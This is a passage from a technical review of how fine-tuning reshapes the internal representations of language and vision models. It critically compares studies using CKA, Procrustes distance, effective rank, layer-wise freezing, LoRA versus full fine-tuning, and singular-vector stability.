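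The movement was also much larger near the output. When Zhou and Srikumar projected the shifts of the part-of-speech clusters onto two dimensions, the shifts spanned 4 by 6 units in layer 2 and 25 by 20 in layer 12. The clusters in the lower layers also tended to move together, which preserves their relative positions.

The claim that fine-tuning "largely" preserves the original structure is based on spatial similarity to the starting model. Zhou and Srikumar computed this similarity for BERT-base throughout fine-tuning on the four separable tasks, and it stayed above 0.5 even in the higher layers. They call this surprisingly high, and it may be, given that they used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate that Merchant and colleagues used for parsing.

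They also compared the training and test examples within a single model. Before fine-tuning, the label clusters of the two sets usually had similar relative distances. Fine-tuning reduced this similarity in every case they could measure. It ended lowest for BERT-small on preposition function, where it fell from 0.82 to 0.44. This was also the only one of 25 model-task combinations in which fine-tuning lowered the probe's accuracy, from 86.3 to 85.1 per cent.

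The coincidence is suggestive but weak evidence that divergence between the two sets causes harm. The test set has 457 examples, so the drop in accuracy amounts to about five prepositions. BERT-base on preposition role had a similar decline in similarity, from 0.82 to 0.52, while its accuracy rose by almost seven points. The result matters more as a warning that a similarity score computed on training data may not hold for new examples, which a fine-tuned model can arrange rather differently.

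### Whether stable label clusters mean an intact geometry

It is tempting to go from "the label clusters keep their relative positions" to "the geometry is intact". The inference fails in several places.

A correlation of 0.5 is not very high, since it means the old distances account for only a quarter of the variance in the new ones. Adding a constant to every distance also leaves the correlation unchanged. Suppose the distances between three clusters are 1, 2 and 3 units, and fine-tuning increases each by 10. The correlation between old and new distances is exactly 1, even though the largest distance was three times the smallest before fine-tuning and is only 18 per cent larger than the smallest afterwards.

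The measure also leaves out the cases where fine-tuning rearranged the data points most. It requires one cluster per label in both models, so Zhou and Srikumar had to exclude the question-type task, where fine-tuning reduced the number of clusters in BERT-base's last layer from 162 to 51.

A more serious gap, which they acknowledge, is that the analysis ignores all structure inside a cluster. Their own experiments show how much that structure can change. They fine-tuned BERT-base on one task and then examined how its last layer arranged prepositions by function, using 40 labels. The table gives the change in each label's distance to its nearest neighbour and the accuracy of a new probe for preposition function.

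| Fine-tuned on | Labels further from nearest neighbour | Labels closer | Average change | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | – | – | 87.75% |
| preposition function | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.58% |
| preposition role | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.53% |
| parts of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.24% |

Fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging moved all 40 preposition labels closer to their neighbours and lowered the probe's score by 4.5 points. Yet part-of-speech tagging is one of the four tasks for which spatial similarity stayed above 0.5. Both results can hold because all prepositions have the same part-of-speech tag. DirectProbe therefore groups them in a single cluster, and the differences between them lie inside it. Tracking only the part-of-speech clusters would suggest that fine-tuning largely preserved the geometry, even though the preposition labels moved closer together.

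Even so, the functions remained linearly separable after part-of-speech training, so the information was still present, though harder to recover on new examples. Merchant and colleagues similarly found with probes that most linguistic properties remained readable, with modest losses. The BERT studies are therefore good evidence that fine-tuning rarely erases linguistic information, and some evidence that it keeps the coarse layout of the labels it trains on. They give little reason to expect the finer arrangement to survive where it isn't useful for the task.

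### Similarity in larger language models

Developers usually fine-tuned BERT, which has about 110 million weights, on one narrow task. Instruction tuning instead trains a large language model on examples that cover many tasks and have ordinary text as answers. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared the released pretrained and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2, a family of open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They chose these models because the fine-tuned versions had supervised training on example answers but no preference training or reinforcement learning.

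The largest model, OLMo 2 32B, changed very little by this measure. CKA between its two versions was above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the final layer. Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens in a text into one vector before computing CKA, so changes that differ from token to token may partly cancel out.

Activations can also move in ways that would affect a frozen probe while CKA stays high. The same researchers measured how far the mean activation had shifted, which does not affect CKA. The shift was below 1 unit in most layers but exceeded 12 in the last five. Activations also become much larger towards the output, so it is unclear how large a shift of 12 is relative to them.

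Measurements on individual tokens show more change. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports token-level CKA for four models before and after fine-tuning on particular tasks.

The largest changes in this comparison were in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where CKA was about 0.7 to 0.9. The models and tasks differ from those of Zhao and colleagues, so averaging over tokens is only one possible reason for the lower scores.

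Small models can change far more. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) pretrained four transformers on Wikipedia text, with 0.4 million to 57 million weights outside the embeddings. They applied full fine-tuning on questions about who did what to whom, saved a checkpoint after every epoch (one pass through the training data), and computed CKA between each checkpoint and the pretrained model. The early layers remained stable, but CKA in the deeper layers fell to between 0.25 and 0.49.

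This does not show that large models would do the same under longer training. The largest of the four was pretrained on only about 1.8 tokens per weight, while a common rule of thumb recommends about 20, so its pretrained geometry may have been unusually unsettled. It also had a lot left to learn, since it scored 44.7 on the task with the pretrained transformer layers frozen and 65.8 after full fine-tuning. An instruction-tuned model that mostly learns a style of answering may need much less rearrangement. Model size, amount of pretraining and task difficulty all vary between these studies, and separating their effects would require an experiment that changes one at a time.

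Chopra saved checkpoints of Gemma 3 more than once per epoch, but tracked cosine similarity and feature lists, not the arrangement of data points. That arrangement can also change with LoRA, as it did in Tonmoy's search models.

### Effective rank after supervised, preference and reinforcement training

Another way to follow the shape of a cloud is to ask how many directions it occupies. Let pᵢ be the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction. The effective rank is

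effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If the variance is spread equally over k directions, the effective rank is k. In the earlier example of four film reviews, the two directions hold 100/101 and 1/101 of the variance, so the effective rank is 1.06. Rotating the points leaves this value unchanged, removing the label direction lowers it to 1, and stretching the points twentyfold along the label direction raises it to 1.65.

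A related measure, α, describes how quickly the variance declines from one principal direction to the next. It comes from fitting a power law to the variances, in which the i-th variance is proportional to i^(−α). The tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first when α is 1, and a hundredth when α is 2. A larger α therefore usually goes with a lower effective rank.

Rotation and uniform scaling change neither measure, so a change in effective rank proves that the shape has changed. But the shape can also change without affecting effective rank. For example, shuffling the activations so that each input gets another input's vector would leave the effective rank exactly the same but destroy the relations between inputs.

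Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, applied both measures to checkpoints of Tülu 3.1 8B, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B. They used the last layer's activation for the last token of each text. Its developers had trained the model in three stages, which had different effects:

- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, steadily increased the effective rank.
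- Direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one, also increased it steadily.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems, steadily decreased it.

The direction of change therefore depends on the training objective, and a result from supervised fine-tuning may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The geometry also changes throughout pretraining, so comparing a fine-tuned model with its pretrained version compares it with only one moment in that process. In the OLMo and Pythia model families, Li and colleagues found that effective rank collapsed early in pretraining, then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank again as variance concentrated along the leading directions.

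Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effective rank of OLMo 2 and Mistral followed nearly the same profile across layers before and after supervised fine-tuning. The two findings need not conflict. Effective rank in the last fifth of the layers was less than about a fifth of its level in the middle layers, so a modest rise in one layer is easy to miss on a scale wide enough to show that difference. The studies also used different models and summarized each text differently.

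Li and colleagues link the contraction during reinforcement learning to a loss of variety in the model's answers. They tested the model on competition maths problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one sampled answer was correct. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems than its predecessor with 16 attempts at each problem but fewer with 256, which is consistent with a narrower range of solutions. However, the researchers describe their findings as mainly correlational, and reinforcement learning could narrow the answers directly, with the lower effective rank as a by-product.

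In another experiment, on pretrained models, they kept only the ten principal directions with the most variance. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions with four options each, fell from 83.8 to 22.5 per cent for Pythia-1B and from 97.0 to 15.5 per cent for OLMo 2 7B. Guessing gives 25 per cent. When they instead removed those ten directions, accuracy was 84.9 and 96.6 per cent, almost the same as before. On this task, the models did not need the directions that dominate CKA. A score of 0.98 after fine-tuning is therefore compatible with substantial change in the many lower-variance directions that the answers depended on.

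## Why the later layers change most

In nearly every study so far, fine-tuning changed the layers near the output most and the early layers least. One explanation is that early layers compute general properties of the input that almost any task can reuse. Another is that training updates the early layers less, because it passes the error signal backwards from the output and little of it may reach them. If early representations are reusable, an interpretability tool such as a probe built on layer 3 should still work after most kinds of fine-tuning. If they are stable only because their updates are small, a different optimiser or learning rate could break the probe.

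Billa tried to separate the two explanations in an endpoint study of 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion weights. Most of the models are transformers, but the set includes Mamba (a state-space model) and RWKV (a recurrent network). All runs used Wikipedia text, and none involved instruction tuning. Some continued the model's pretraining objective or a close variant, such as filling in masked spans. Others used SimCSE or Barlow Twins, which train a model to give two noisy versions of a sentence similar vectors. Billa groups these two as contrastive objectives.

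### Change at seven depths

Billa averaged the activations over the tokens of each of 290 inputs and computed the Procrustes distance from the starting model at seven depths, from 10 to 100 per cent of the way through the network. For BERT-base trained further to predict masked words, the distances from shallowest to deepest were 0.066, 0.098, 0.113, 0.151, 0.205, 0.243 and 0.330. A straight line fitted to these points rises by 0.265 from one end of the network to the other.

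The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs that did not use the control described below. These runs cover 38 pairs of model and objective, each trained in five ways: full fine-tuning with lower learning rates for earlier layers, full fine-tuning with one learning rate throughout, LoRA, training with frozen normalisation weights, and training with the lower half of the layers frozen. Freezing the lower half makes a positive slope almost inevitable, but the slope was also positive in 151 of the other 152 runs.

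The slope can be positive even when later layers don't consistently change more, though. When Billa trained Pythia-160M with SimCSE, the distances were 0.13, 0.98, 1.18, 1.17, 1.17, 1.14 and 0.57. The middle of the network changed about twice as much as the final layer. The slope is 0.42 across all seven points, but about −0.34 without the first.

Models also differ in how much of the change falls in the final layer. Billa added up the change in CKA over the seven depths and reports that the final layer accounted for 42 per cent of the total in BERT-base and 99 per cent in GPT-2, although his table gives 41.4 and 98.0. The contrast depends partly on the measure. In one GPT-2 run on next-word prediction, the final layer's share is 98.5 per cent by CKA but 62 per cent by Procrustes distance.

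The gap between Procrustes distance and CKA suggests that CKA missed some changes in earlier layers. In one OPT-125M run, CKA changed by only 0.001 near the end of the network, where the Procrustes distance was 0.257. In BERT-base, CKA changed by 0.047 at a similar distance of 0.243. OPT's CKA score probably changed less because a few high-variance directions dominate its activations and therefore the score. The CKA figures for GPT-2 and OPT are therefore weak evidence that a probe trained before fine-tuning can still be trusted in their earlier layers.

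The objective also affects how steeply change rises with depth. Before training, Billa compared the error signals that the old and new objectives produce at the last layer. In eight of nine models, the rise tended to be steeper when these signals were less similar. In BERT-base, the average slope was 0.26 for masked words, 0.53 for SimCSE and 1.09 for next-sentence prediction. The slope for next-sentence prediction was high even though BERT was also pretrained on that objective. Billa attributes this to a biased output head, which classified 88 per cent of sentence pairs as consecutive when only half were.

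The task also matters when only a small part of the network can change. *SliceFine* (2025) fine-tunes small slices of a model's weight matrices and compares CKA for slices of different rank. On two paraphrase-detection tasks, CKA in the final layer stayed high even at larger ranks, but on sentiment and grammatical acceptability tasks, the upper layers moved further from the starting model as the rank grew.

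### Giving every layer the same step

To test whether late layers change more only because they receive larger updates, Billa rescaled every update. If the optimiser proposes a change ΔW_ℓ to the weights W_ℓ of layer ℓ, the equal-step control applies

W_ℓ ← W_ℓ + 0.001 × (‖W_ℓ‖ / ‖ΔW_ℓ‖) × ΔW_ℓ

Every layer then moves by 0.1 per cent of its own weight norm at each step, in the direction of the optimiser's update. If unequal update sizes explain the whole pattern, the slope should disappear.

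Billa applied the control to five transformers with two block designs. In sequential blocks, the MLP reads the residual stream after attention has added its output. In parallel blocks, attention and the MLP read the same stream, and the block adds their outputs. The table gives the slope under ordinary full fine-tuning, then the slope with equal steps.

| Objective | BERT-base (sequential) | OPT-125M (sequential) | GPT-2 medium (sequential) | Pythia-160M (parallel) | CodeGen-350M (parallel) |
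|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction, as in pretraining | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 0.27 → 0.16 |
| Masked spans | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.19 → 0.39 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.31 → 0.16 |
| SimCSE | 0.55 → 0.67 | 0.33 → −0.23 | 0.85 → −0.01 | 0.42 → −0.11 | 0.40 → −0.15 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.64 → 0.67 | 0.30 → 0.35 | 0.65 → 0.38 | 0.28 → −0.24 | 0.28 → −0.16 |

The slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases for sequential models. For parallel models, Billa counts 2 of 8, treating Pythia's slope of 0.02 on masked spans as a collapse although it is also positive. The training objective mattered at least as much as whether the model was sequential or parallel. All six clearly negative or near-zero slopes outside Pythia's two word-prediction tasks came from contrastive objectives.

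The difference between designs reversed at a larger scale. Billa repeated the control on next-word prediction with one larger model of each design. The equal-step slope was 0.10 for OPT-1.3B, down from 0.30 in the small OPT, and 0.27 for Pythia-1.4B, up from zero. He describes the gap as narrowing, and it did shrink from 0.30 to 0.17, but the parallel model, Pythia, now had the steeper slope. With only two parallel models at the small scale and one at the larger, the effect of block design is hard to separate from the effects of the models' other differences.

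### What equal steps can and cannot establish

On word prediction, the late layers of BERT, OPT and GPT-2 changed more even when every layer took steps of the same relative size, which rules out the simplest version of the second explanation. But in Pythia-160M, the slope on next-word prediction depended on unequal steps.

The negative slopes on contrastive objectives are harder to interpret because the control changed far more than the balance between layers. Billa chose the step size to produce about as much total change as ordinary training, but in the six contrastive runs where the slope collapsed, the Procrustes distance was at least 0.75 at every depth, more than half its maximum value. At the shallowest depth, OPT's distance under SimCSE rose from 0.009 to 1.19. Equal steps changed every layer so much in these runs that they left little room for a slope in either direction.

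Billa's own explanation is that contrastive objectives send almost no signal to the early layers of these models, so rescaling turns tiny, mostly random updates into full-sized ones. If so, the negative slopes show that large random updates can disrupt early layers. That is unsurprising, and the slopes are little evidence of how those layers behave in ordinary fine-tuning.

Pythia's flat slope on next-word prediction also comes from fitting a straight line to a curve. With equal steps, the distance rose from 0.37 at the shallowest depth to 0.96 at 40 per cent depth, then fell to 0.48 at the output.

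A positive slope does not prove that early representations are reusable, because changes accumulate in the residual stream. If each of twelve layers shifted the stream by the same amount in an unrelated direction, the total shift after the last layer would be √12, or about 3.5, times the shift after the first. Unless the stream grew as fast, the profile would slope upwards even though every layer contributed equally. As Billa acknowledges, equal steps in the weights may also have unequal effects on the activations.

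His runs with the lower half frozen indicate roughly how much this accumulation matters in ordinary training. On word prediction, freezing those layers reduced the final layer's distance by only 6 per cent in BERT-base, 7 per cent in GPT-2 and 16 per cent in Pythia-160M, compared with training all layers at one rate. Most of the final layer's change therefore did not depend on changes in the lower half. Accumulation could still be important under the equal-step control, where the early layers moved much more.

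Freezing the early layers is also a better test of whether they can be reused, because it shows whether a model can learn the task without changing them. Billa trained only the top layers of BERT-base and Mamba-130M and checked how many they needed to come within 5 per cent of the loss from full fine-tuning. On word prediction, Mamba needed 2 of its 24 layers and BERT needed 6 of its 12. On next-sentence prediction, BERT needed only its top layer. With SimCSE, both models needed every layer. The SimCSE result may exaggerate the need for change, since SimCSE losses in a related experiment were only about 0.001 to 0.009, and 5 per cent of such a small loss is a very strict margin.

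These results and the freezing experiments of Merchant and colleagues support the reusability of early layers for objectives close to pretraining and for some classification tasks, but not in general. The practical risk is greatest when someone assumes an early-layer probe is safe and then fine-tunes with an unusual objective or a much higher learning rate.

### Blocks of similar late layers

An earlier study, *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (Phang, Liu and Bowman, 2021), suggests that a late layer can look very different after fine-tuning without adding much new computation. The researchers fine-tuned three BERT-like models (RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA) on twelve language tasks. They then used CKA to compare every pair of layers, looking only at the special token that the classifier uses for its prediction.

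In almost all the RoBERTa and ALBERT models, the layers fell into two blocks, with each layer resembling those in its own block but not those in the other. When ALBERT was trained on a small task about whether one sentence follows from another, the early block covered roughly the first 10 layers and the late block the remaining 14. The early block still resembled the pretrained model, but the late block didn't resemble any of the pretrained layers. Two runs with different random seeds produced similar late blocks, so the task seems to have determined much of the new arrangement.

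Phang and colleagues suspected that the model had largely solved the task by the start of the late block and that the remaining layers passed the answer along. They tested this by connecting an intermediate layer directly to the trained classifier, without retraining. RoBERTa scored 95.5 on a set of restaurant and shop reviews without its top four layers, compared with 96.1 for the whole network. For many tasks, the top few layers of RoBERTa and ALBERT could also be removed with little effect on performance.

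A large distance at layer 20 in a depth profile may come from weights at layer 10. If a middle layer writes a task representation into the residual stream and later layers leave it there, all of those later layers will score as heavily changed. Fine-tuned ELECTRA mostly lacked the late block, and its accuracy fell quickly when the researchers removed even one or two layers. They suggest that its different pretraining task, detecting replaced words, may be responsible. The block pattern is therefore not universal even among similar models, and the study did not include the large text-generating models in use today.

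### LoRA and full fine-tuning, layer by layer

Billa's tables let readers compare LoRA with full fine-tuning at each depth. His LoRA runs used rank 8 and adapted every layer. The closest counterpart is full fine-tuning with one learning rate for all layers. The table gives Procrustes distances from the starting model for four of the 38 pairs of model and objective.

| Model and objective | Method | 10% depth | 60% depth | Final layer |
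|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, masked words | full | 0.088 | 0.171 | 0.344 |
| | LoRA | 0.043 | 0.122 | 0.308 |
| GPT-2 medium, next word | full | 0.101 | 0.095 | 0.813 |
| | LoRA | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.574 |
| Pythia-160M, SimCSE | full | 0.245 | 1.13 | 0.632 |
| | LoRA | 0.009 | 0.047 | 0.478 |
| RWKV-169M, next word | full | 0.041 | 0.186 | 0.447 |
| | LoRA | 0.036 | 0.170 | 0.811 |

LoRA changed the final layer less than full fine-tuning did in 34 of the 38 pairs. In Pythia-160M it also left the middle of the network almost unchanged, while full fine-tuning rearranged it. RWKV is the clearest of the four exceptions. The two methods changed it by similar amounts up to 90 per cent depth (0.305 for LoRA and 0.296 for full fine-tuning), but LoRA changed the final layer almost twice as much. In the other three, the difference was at most 0.02.

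Billa used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ in every run, so the learning rate does not obviously explain the RWKV result. But it could explain part of the general pattern. Developers often train LoRA at a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so 2 × 10⁻⁵ may have left many of the LoRA models undertrained. Billa did not match the two methods on how well they learned the objective, and an adapter that has learned less will usually have changed less. He also used only LoRA above 1.4 billion weights, so his results don't allow a comparison of the two methods in larger models.

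Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deal with this problem better in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*. They fine-tuned vision models on tasks with at most ten labelled images per class, picking a range of learning rates for each method separately and averaging the predictions from all the resulting models. In the last three layers of a 12-block transformer, full fine-tuning produced clearly lower CKA with the starting model than LoRA did. Both methods preserved the first layer.

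In this study, LoRA averaged 77.7 per cent accuracy over 6,000 tasks and full fine-tuning averaged 76.8, so a better fit cannot explain why full fine-tuning changed the deep layers more. Luo and colleagues present the larger change as a more thorough adaptation to the task. If so, it did not make full fine-tuning more accurate than LoRA, which was slightly ahead on nine of the ten datasets.

Full fine-tuning also changed the activations more than LoRA did, while changing the weights much less. The norm of its update was 0.01 to 0.07 per block, compared with 0.4 to 1.0 for LoRA. Tonmoy's comparison with random matrices showed that the direction of an update can matter far more than its size. One possible explanation, which Luo and colleagues did not test, is that full fine-tuning acted on directions in which the images' activations were large, while much of LoRA's update acted on directions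 in which they were small.

Full fine-tuning can also change the weights more than LoRA does. In the reinforcement-learning runs described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA's total weight change was about a seventh of full fine-tuning's, and LoRA left the embedding, output and normalisation weights unchanged. Neither method therefore consistently changes the weights more, and the size of the weight change is a poor guide to which method has changed the activations more.

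In a third comparison, Zeisler and colleagues tested protein models with full fine-tuning and with QLoRA, which rounds the frozen weights to 4 bits and trains LoRA adapters on top. Both methods mostly preserved the early layers and changed the middle and late ones, but the changes were smaller under QLoRA. Task scores were usually within about 5 per cent of each other. QLoRA also grouped proteins with similar labels less tightly, mainly in the later layers.

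For several larger models, the researchers had to run full fine-tuning at a tenth of the learning rate they used for QLoRA. The smaller change under QLoRA is therefore unlikely to come from a low learning rate, as it might in Billa's runs. Rounding the weights could also shift the activations, but that would normally increase QLoRA's distance from the starting model.

The difference between the methods still varied with the model and the task. In the Profluent-E1 models, QLoRA and full fine-tuning ended with nearly the same geometry at most depths. In the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 model, they agreed at almost every layer after training on solubility, but diverged earlier and further on two other tasks. In Ankh Base, they differed most in the early and middle layers and converged towards the end. Ankh was difficult to train, and for one of its tasks the researchers gave QLoRA a tenth of the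 learning rate they used for full fine-tuning, though they usually gave QLoRA the higher rate. Poorly matched training may explain some of Ankh's unusual pattern, although the two rates were equal on two other tasks.

Across these studies, full fine-tuning usually changes the deep layers more than LoRA does, but a LoRA adapter can add something quite new while changing the total activation only slightly. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) separates the adapter's contribution from the base model's activations and computes CKA between the two. They were least similar in the middle of the network, with a CKA of 0.05 to 0.08 at layer 18, compared with 0.55 to 0.69 in the deep layers. In an early layer where the adapter's contribution had a CKA of only 0.35 with the base activations, the combined activations still had a CKA of 0.999 with them. The layers where the adapter's contribution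 least resembles the base activations can therefore differ from those where the total changes most. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* argues that neither set necessarily has the greatest causal effect on the output.

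## What LoRA and full fine-tuning do to the singular vectors of the weights

The size of a weight update is a poor indicator of its effects, so it helps to look at which singular vectors the update changes. Full fine-tuning usually barely changes the directions of the leading singular vectors. LoRA often preserves most of them too, but adds new ones among them.

### How far an update can turn a singular vector

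Let W₀ be a pretrained matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and let E be the update. The spectral norm ‖E‖₂ is the largest singular value of E. If θ is the angle between the leading singular vector before and after fine-tuning, a theorem that Per-Åke Wedin proved in 1972 implies

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖₂ / (σ₁ − σ₂)

The gap σ₁ − σ₂ is the difference between the two largest singular values. If the update is small compared with this gap, the leading singular direction still has the largest singular value and mixes only slightly with the other directions.

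Suppose σ₁ is 20, σ₂ is 15, and the update has an overall size, or Frobenius norm, of 4. Its spectral norm is also 4 if it has rank one, but 4/√4,096, or 0.0625, if it is spread evenly over 4,096 directions.

| Update with Frobenius norm 4 | Spectral norm | Bound on sin θ | Largest possible turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank one | 4 | 1.6 | no guarantee |
| Rank 8, spread evenly | 1.41 | 0.57 | 34° |
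| Rank 4,096, spread evenly | 0.0625 | 0.025 | 1.4° |

Full fine-tuning spreads its changes across many directions, though never perfectly evenly. When Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on MultiNLI, the full fine-tuning updates consistently had an effective rank above 400, in a model with 768 coordinates per layer. A rank-8 LoRA update has an effective rank of at most 8.

The bound describes the worst case, so a singular vector may stay in place even when the bound doesn't guarantee it. For example, if E is a positive multiple of u₁v₁ᵀ, where u₁ and v₁ are the leading output and input directions, the update strengthens them without turning them, however large the multiple is.

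A similar bound holds for every other singular vector, with the distance to the nearest other singular value in place of σ₁ − σ₂. This distance can be tiny for vectors further down the list. If 4,096 singular values were evenly spaced between 0 and 20, neighbours would be about 0.005 apart, and even the evenly spread update would be too large for the bound to guarantee anything. Vectors with nearly equal singular values can also mix or swap ranks while the space they jointly span hardly changes. A low cosine between the 200th vectors before and after fine-tuning is therefore much weaker evidence of a new direction than a low cosine between the top vectors.

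### Stable leading vectors after ordinary fine-tuning

Real models fit this pattern. Yu and colleagues compared singular vectors before and after fine-tuning in 14 vision models and 18 language models, including several versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The leading 30 vectors stayed closely aligned with the originals. Alignment was weaker in deeper layers and for vectors with smaller singular values. Attention matrices were more stable than feed-forward matrices.

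This stability comes mostly from the updates being small relative to the pretrained matrix. Where an update was large, its alignment with the pretrained directions could still keep only the first few singular vectors in place. By the 100th direction, the cosine between the update's directions and the pretrained ones was below 0.1.

Some of the measured stability may reflect training that barely changed the pretrained weights. Most of the models were public checkpoints that different developers had fine-tuned in different ways, and Yu and colleagues note that some developers had effectively frozen the pretrained layers or used very small learning rates. They suggest this is why they found no consistent relationship between the stability of a model's singular vectors and its performance.

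The leading singular vectors do not always stay stable during fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues pretrained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 images and then fine-tuned it to classify them, once with the true labels and once with shuffled ones. The leading singular vectors turned much faster and further with shuffled labels. Yu and colleagues conclude that stability depends on a match between the new task and what the model has already learned. That may be right, but a network trained on shuffled labels has to memorise its examples, which could require larger updates. According to their own analysis, larger updates would be enough to turn the vectors. Comparing the two runs at equal update size would distinguish these explanations.

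The amount of pretraining also mattered. In the same kind of small vision transformer, the singular vectors shifted considerably early in pretraining and then settled. After further training on a new task or new images, the vectors stayed closer to the originals in models pretrained on 50,000 images than in models pretrained on 1,000. The difference might be much smaller between two large language models, which are both extensively pretrained.

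### Whether fine-tuning reuses the old directions

Yu and colleagues make a stronger claim than that the singular vectors are stable. They argue that pretraining establishes a reusable set of directions and that fine-tuning mostly adjusts how strongly the network uses each one. Part of their evidence is the swap test on BERT, in which restoring the pretrained singular vectors hardly affected accuracy but substituting random vectors reduced it sharply. Exchanging the leading 30 vectors between models fine-tuned on different tasks also usually had little effect.

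But swapping vectors that have barely moved proves little. Suppose the input and output vectors of a fine-tuned pair each have a cosine of 0.99 with their pretrained counterparts. Restoring the old pair changes that component of the matrix by 20 per cent of its size, while substituting an unrelated pair changes it by 141 per cent. The random swap also leaves the singular vectors no longer perpendicular, as the researchers acknowledge. A fairer control would turn each vector by the same small angle as fine-tuning did, but in a random direction. If accuracy fell, the direction of the movement would matter.

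The exchange between tasks has the same weakness. Both models started from the same BERT, so if each stayed within 8 degrees of it, they are at most 16 degrees apart. The swaps also left the remaining singular vectors in their fine-tuned state, so those vectors could still hold much of what the model had learned.

A more convincing experiment in the same paper removed singular components from fine-tuned models. Task performance fell immediately when the strongest components were removed first, but when the weakest were removed first, over 90 per cent could go on some tasks with almost no loss. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned model still depends on the leading directions, which are also stable.

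In most of the models, the singular values, which give the strengths of the singular vectors, also hardly changed. In the last feed-forward block of ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, they changed by less than 0.2 per cent overall. The clearest exceptions were image models pretrained to match pictures with text, where the overall change reached 102 per cent. If the leading vectors and their strengths are both almost unchanged, the adaptation must come from small rotations, weaker directions or parts of the network outside these matrices.

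### Training inside the pretrained directions

Yu and colleagues also tested reuse by building it into training. They wrote each selected matrix as

W = U(Σ + A)Vᵀ

and froze the pretrained U, Σ and V. All entries of A were zero except those in its top-left block, a trainable matrix with 300 rows and 300 columns. They applied this to two feed-forward matrices in each of the last two layers of DeBERTa-v3-base, so they trained 4 × 300 × 300 = 360,000 numbers, or 0.2 per cent of the model, along with a small output layer for each task.

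The method averaged 86.7 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, compared with 88.3 for full fine-tuning and about 88.6 for LoRA with 1.33 million trainable parameters. Its scores are respectable given how few parameters it trains, but on the two largest tasks it fell 2.5 and 3.2 points short of full fine-tuning.

The experiment cannot show that adjusting strengths is enough, because a full block can mix directions as well as reweight them. Take just two directions, with strengths 3 and 2, and add 1 to each off-diagonal entry:

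Σ + A = [3 1; 1 2]

The singular values are now 3.62 and 1.38, and the leading singular vector has turned by 32 degrees. Only the 4 × 300 = 1,200 diagonal entries change the strengths of the pretrained singular vectors without mixing them. The other 99.7 per cent of the trainable entries could rotate these vectors into one another. Training the diagonal alone would test the reweighting hypothesis directly.

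The block confines the change to the space spanned by 300 of the 768 pretrained directions on each side. This restriction is mild, because a random direction has, on average, 39 per cent of its squared length inside such a space.

On MultiNLI, it also made only a modest difference whether the block of 200 directions being trained was leading, middle or trailing. The leading directions may be essential for what the model can already do, but new behaviour does not seem to depend on them in particular.

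### Intruder dimensions in LoRA models

LoRA can concentrate an update of the same size in far fewer directions, so the bound gives its leading vectors less protection. Shuttleworth and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, define a singular vector yⱼ of the fine-tuned matrix as an intruder dimension if

max over i of |cos(yⱼ, xᵢ)| < ε

where the xᵢ are all the singular vectors of the pretrained matrix and ε is a threshold. (Their printed formula omits the absolute value, but the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary.) They counted intruders as follows:

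1. Compute the singular value decomposition of the pretrained and fine-tuned matrices.
2. Take the k output directions of the fine-tuned matrix with the largest singular values, usually k = 10.
3. For each one, find its highest cosine with any output direction of the pretrained matrix.
4. Count it as an intruder if that cosine is below ε.
5. Repeat for every weight matrix and add up the counts.

It may seem impossible for a vector to be unlike every member of a set that spans the whole space. In many dimensions it is easy. If y has an equal component along each of 4,096 perpendicular unit vectors, then

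y = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₄₀₉₆) / 64

A vector that sums 4,096 orthonormal singular vectors, each weighted by 1/64, has length 1, because 4,096 × (1/64)² = 1. Its cosine with each original vector is 1/64, or about 0.016, so it is nearly orthogonal to each of them even though it is a combination of them.

The researchers examined RoBERTa models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 64, along with public versions of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions and of LLaMA2-7B trained on code or mathematics. The RoBERTa models consistently had intruders at ranks up to 16. LLaMA2-7B still had them at rank 256, but a version trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 did not. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any among their top ten vectors, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9. Four variants of LoRA (AdaLoRA, LoRA+, PiSSA and VeRA) all produced intruders, and the random seed made almost no difference.

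LoRA and full fine-tuning differ less outside the leading singular vectors. Across the entire weight matrices of LLaMA2-7B models trained on code, the two methods produced similar numbers of intruders. The researchers suggest that learning code required a large change because the pretraining data was mostly natural language. The safest conclusion is that full fine-tuning rarely puts a new direction among the leading singular vectors.

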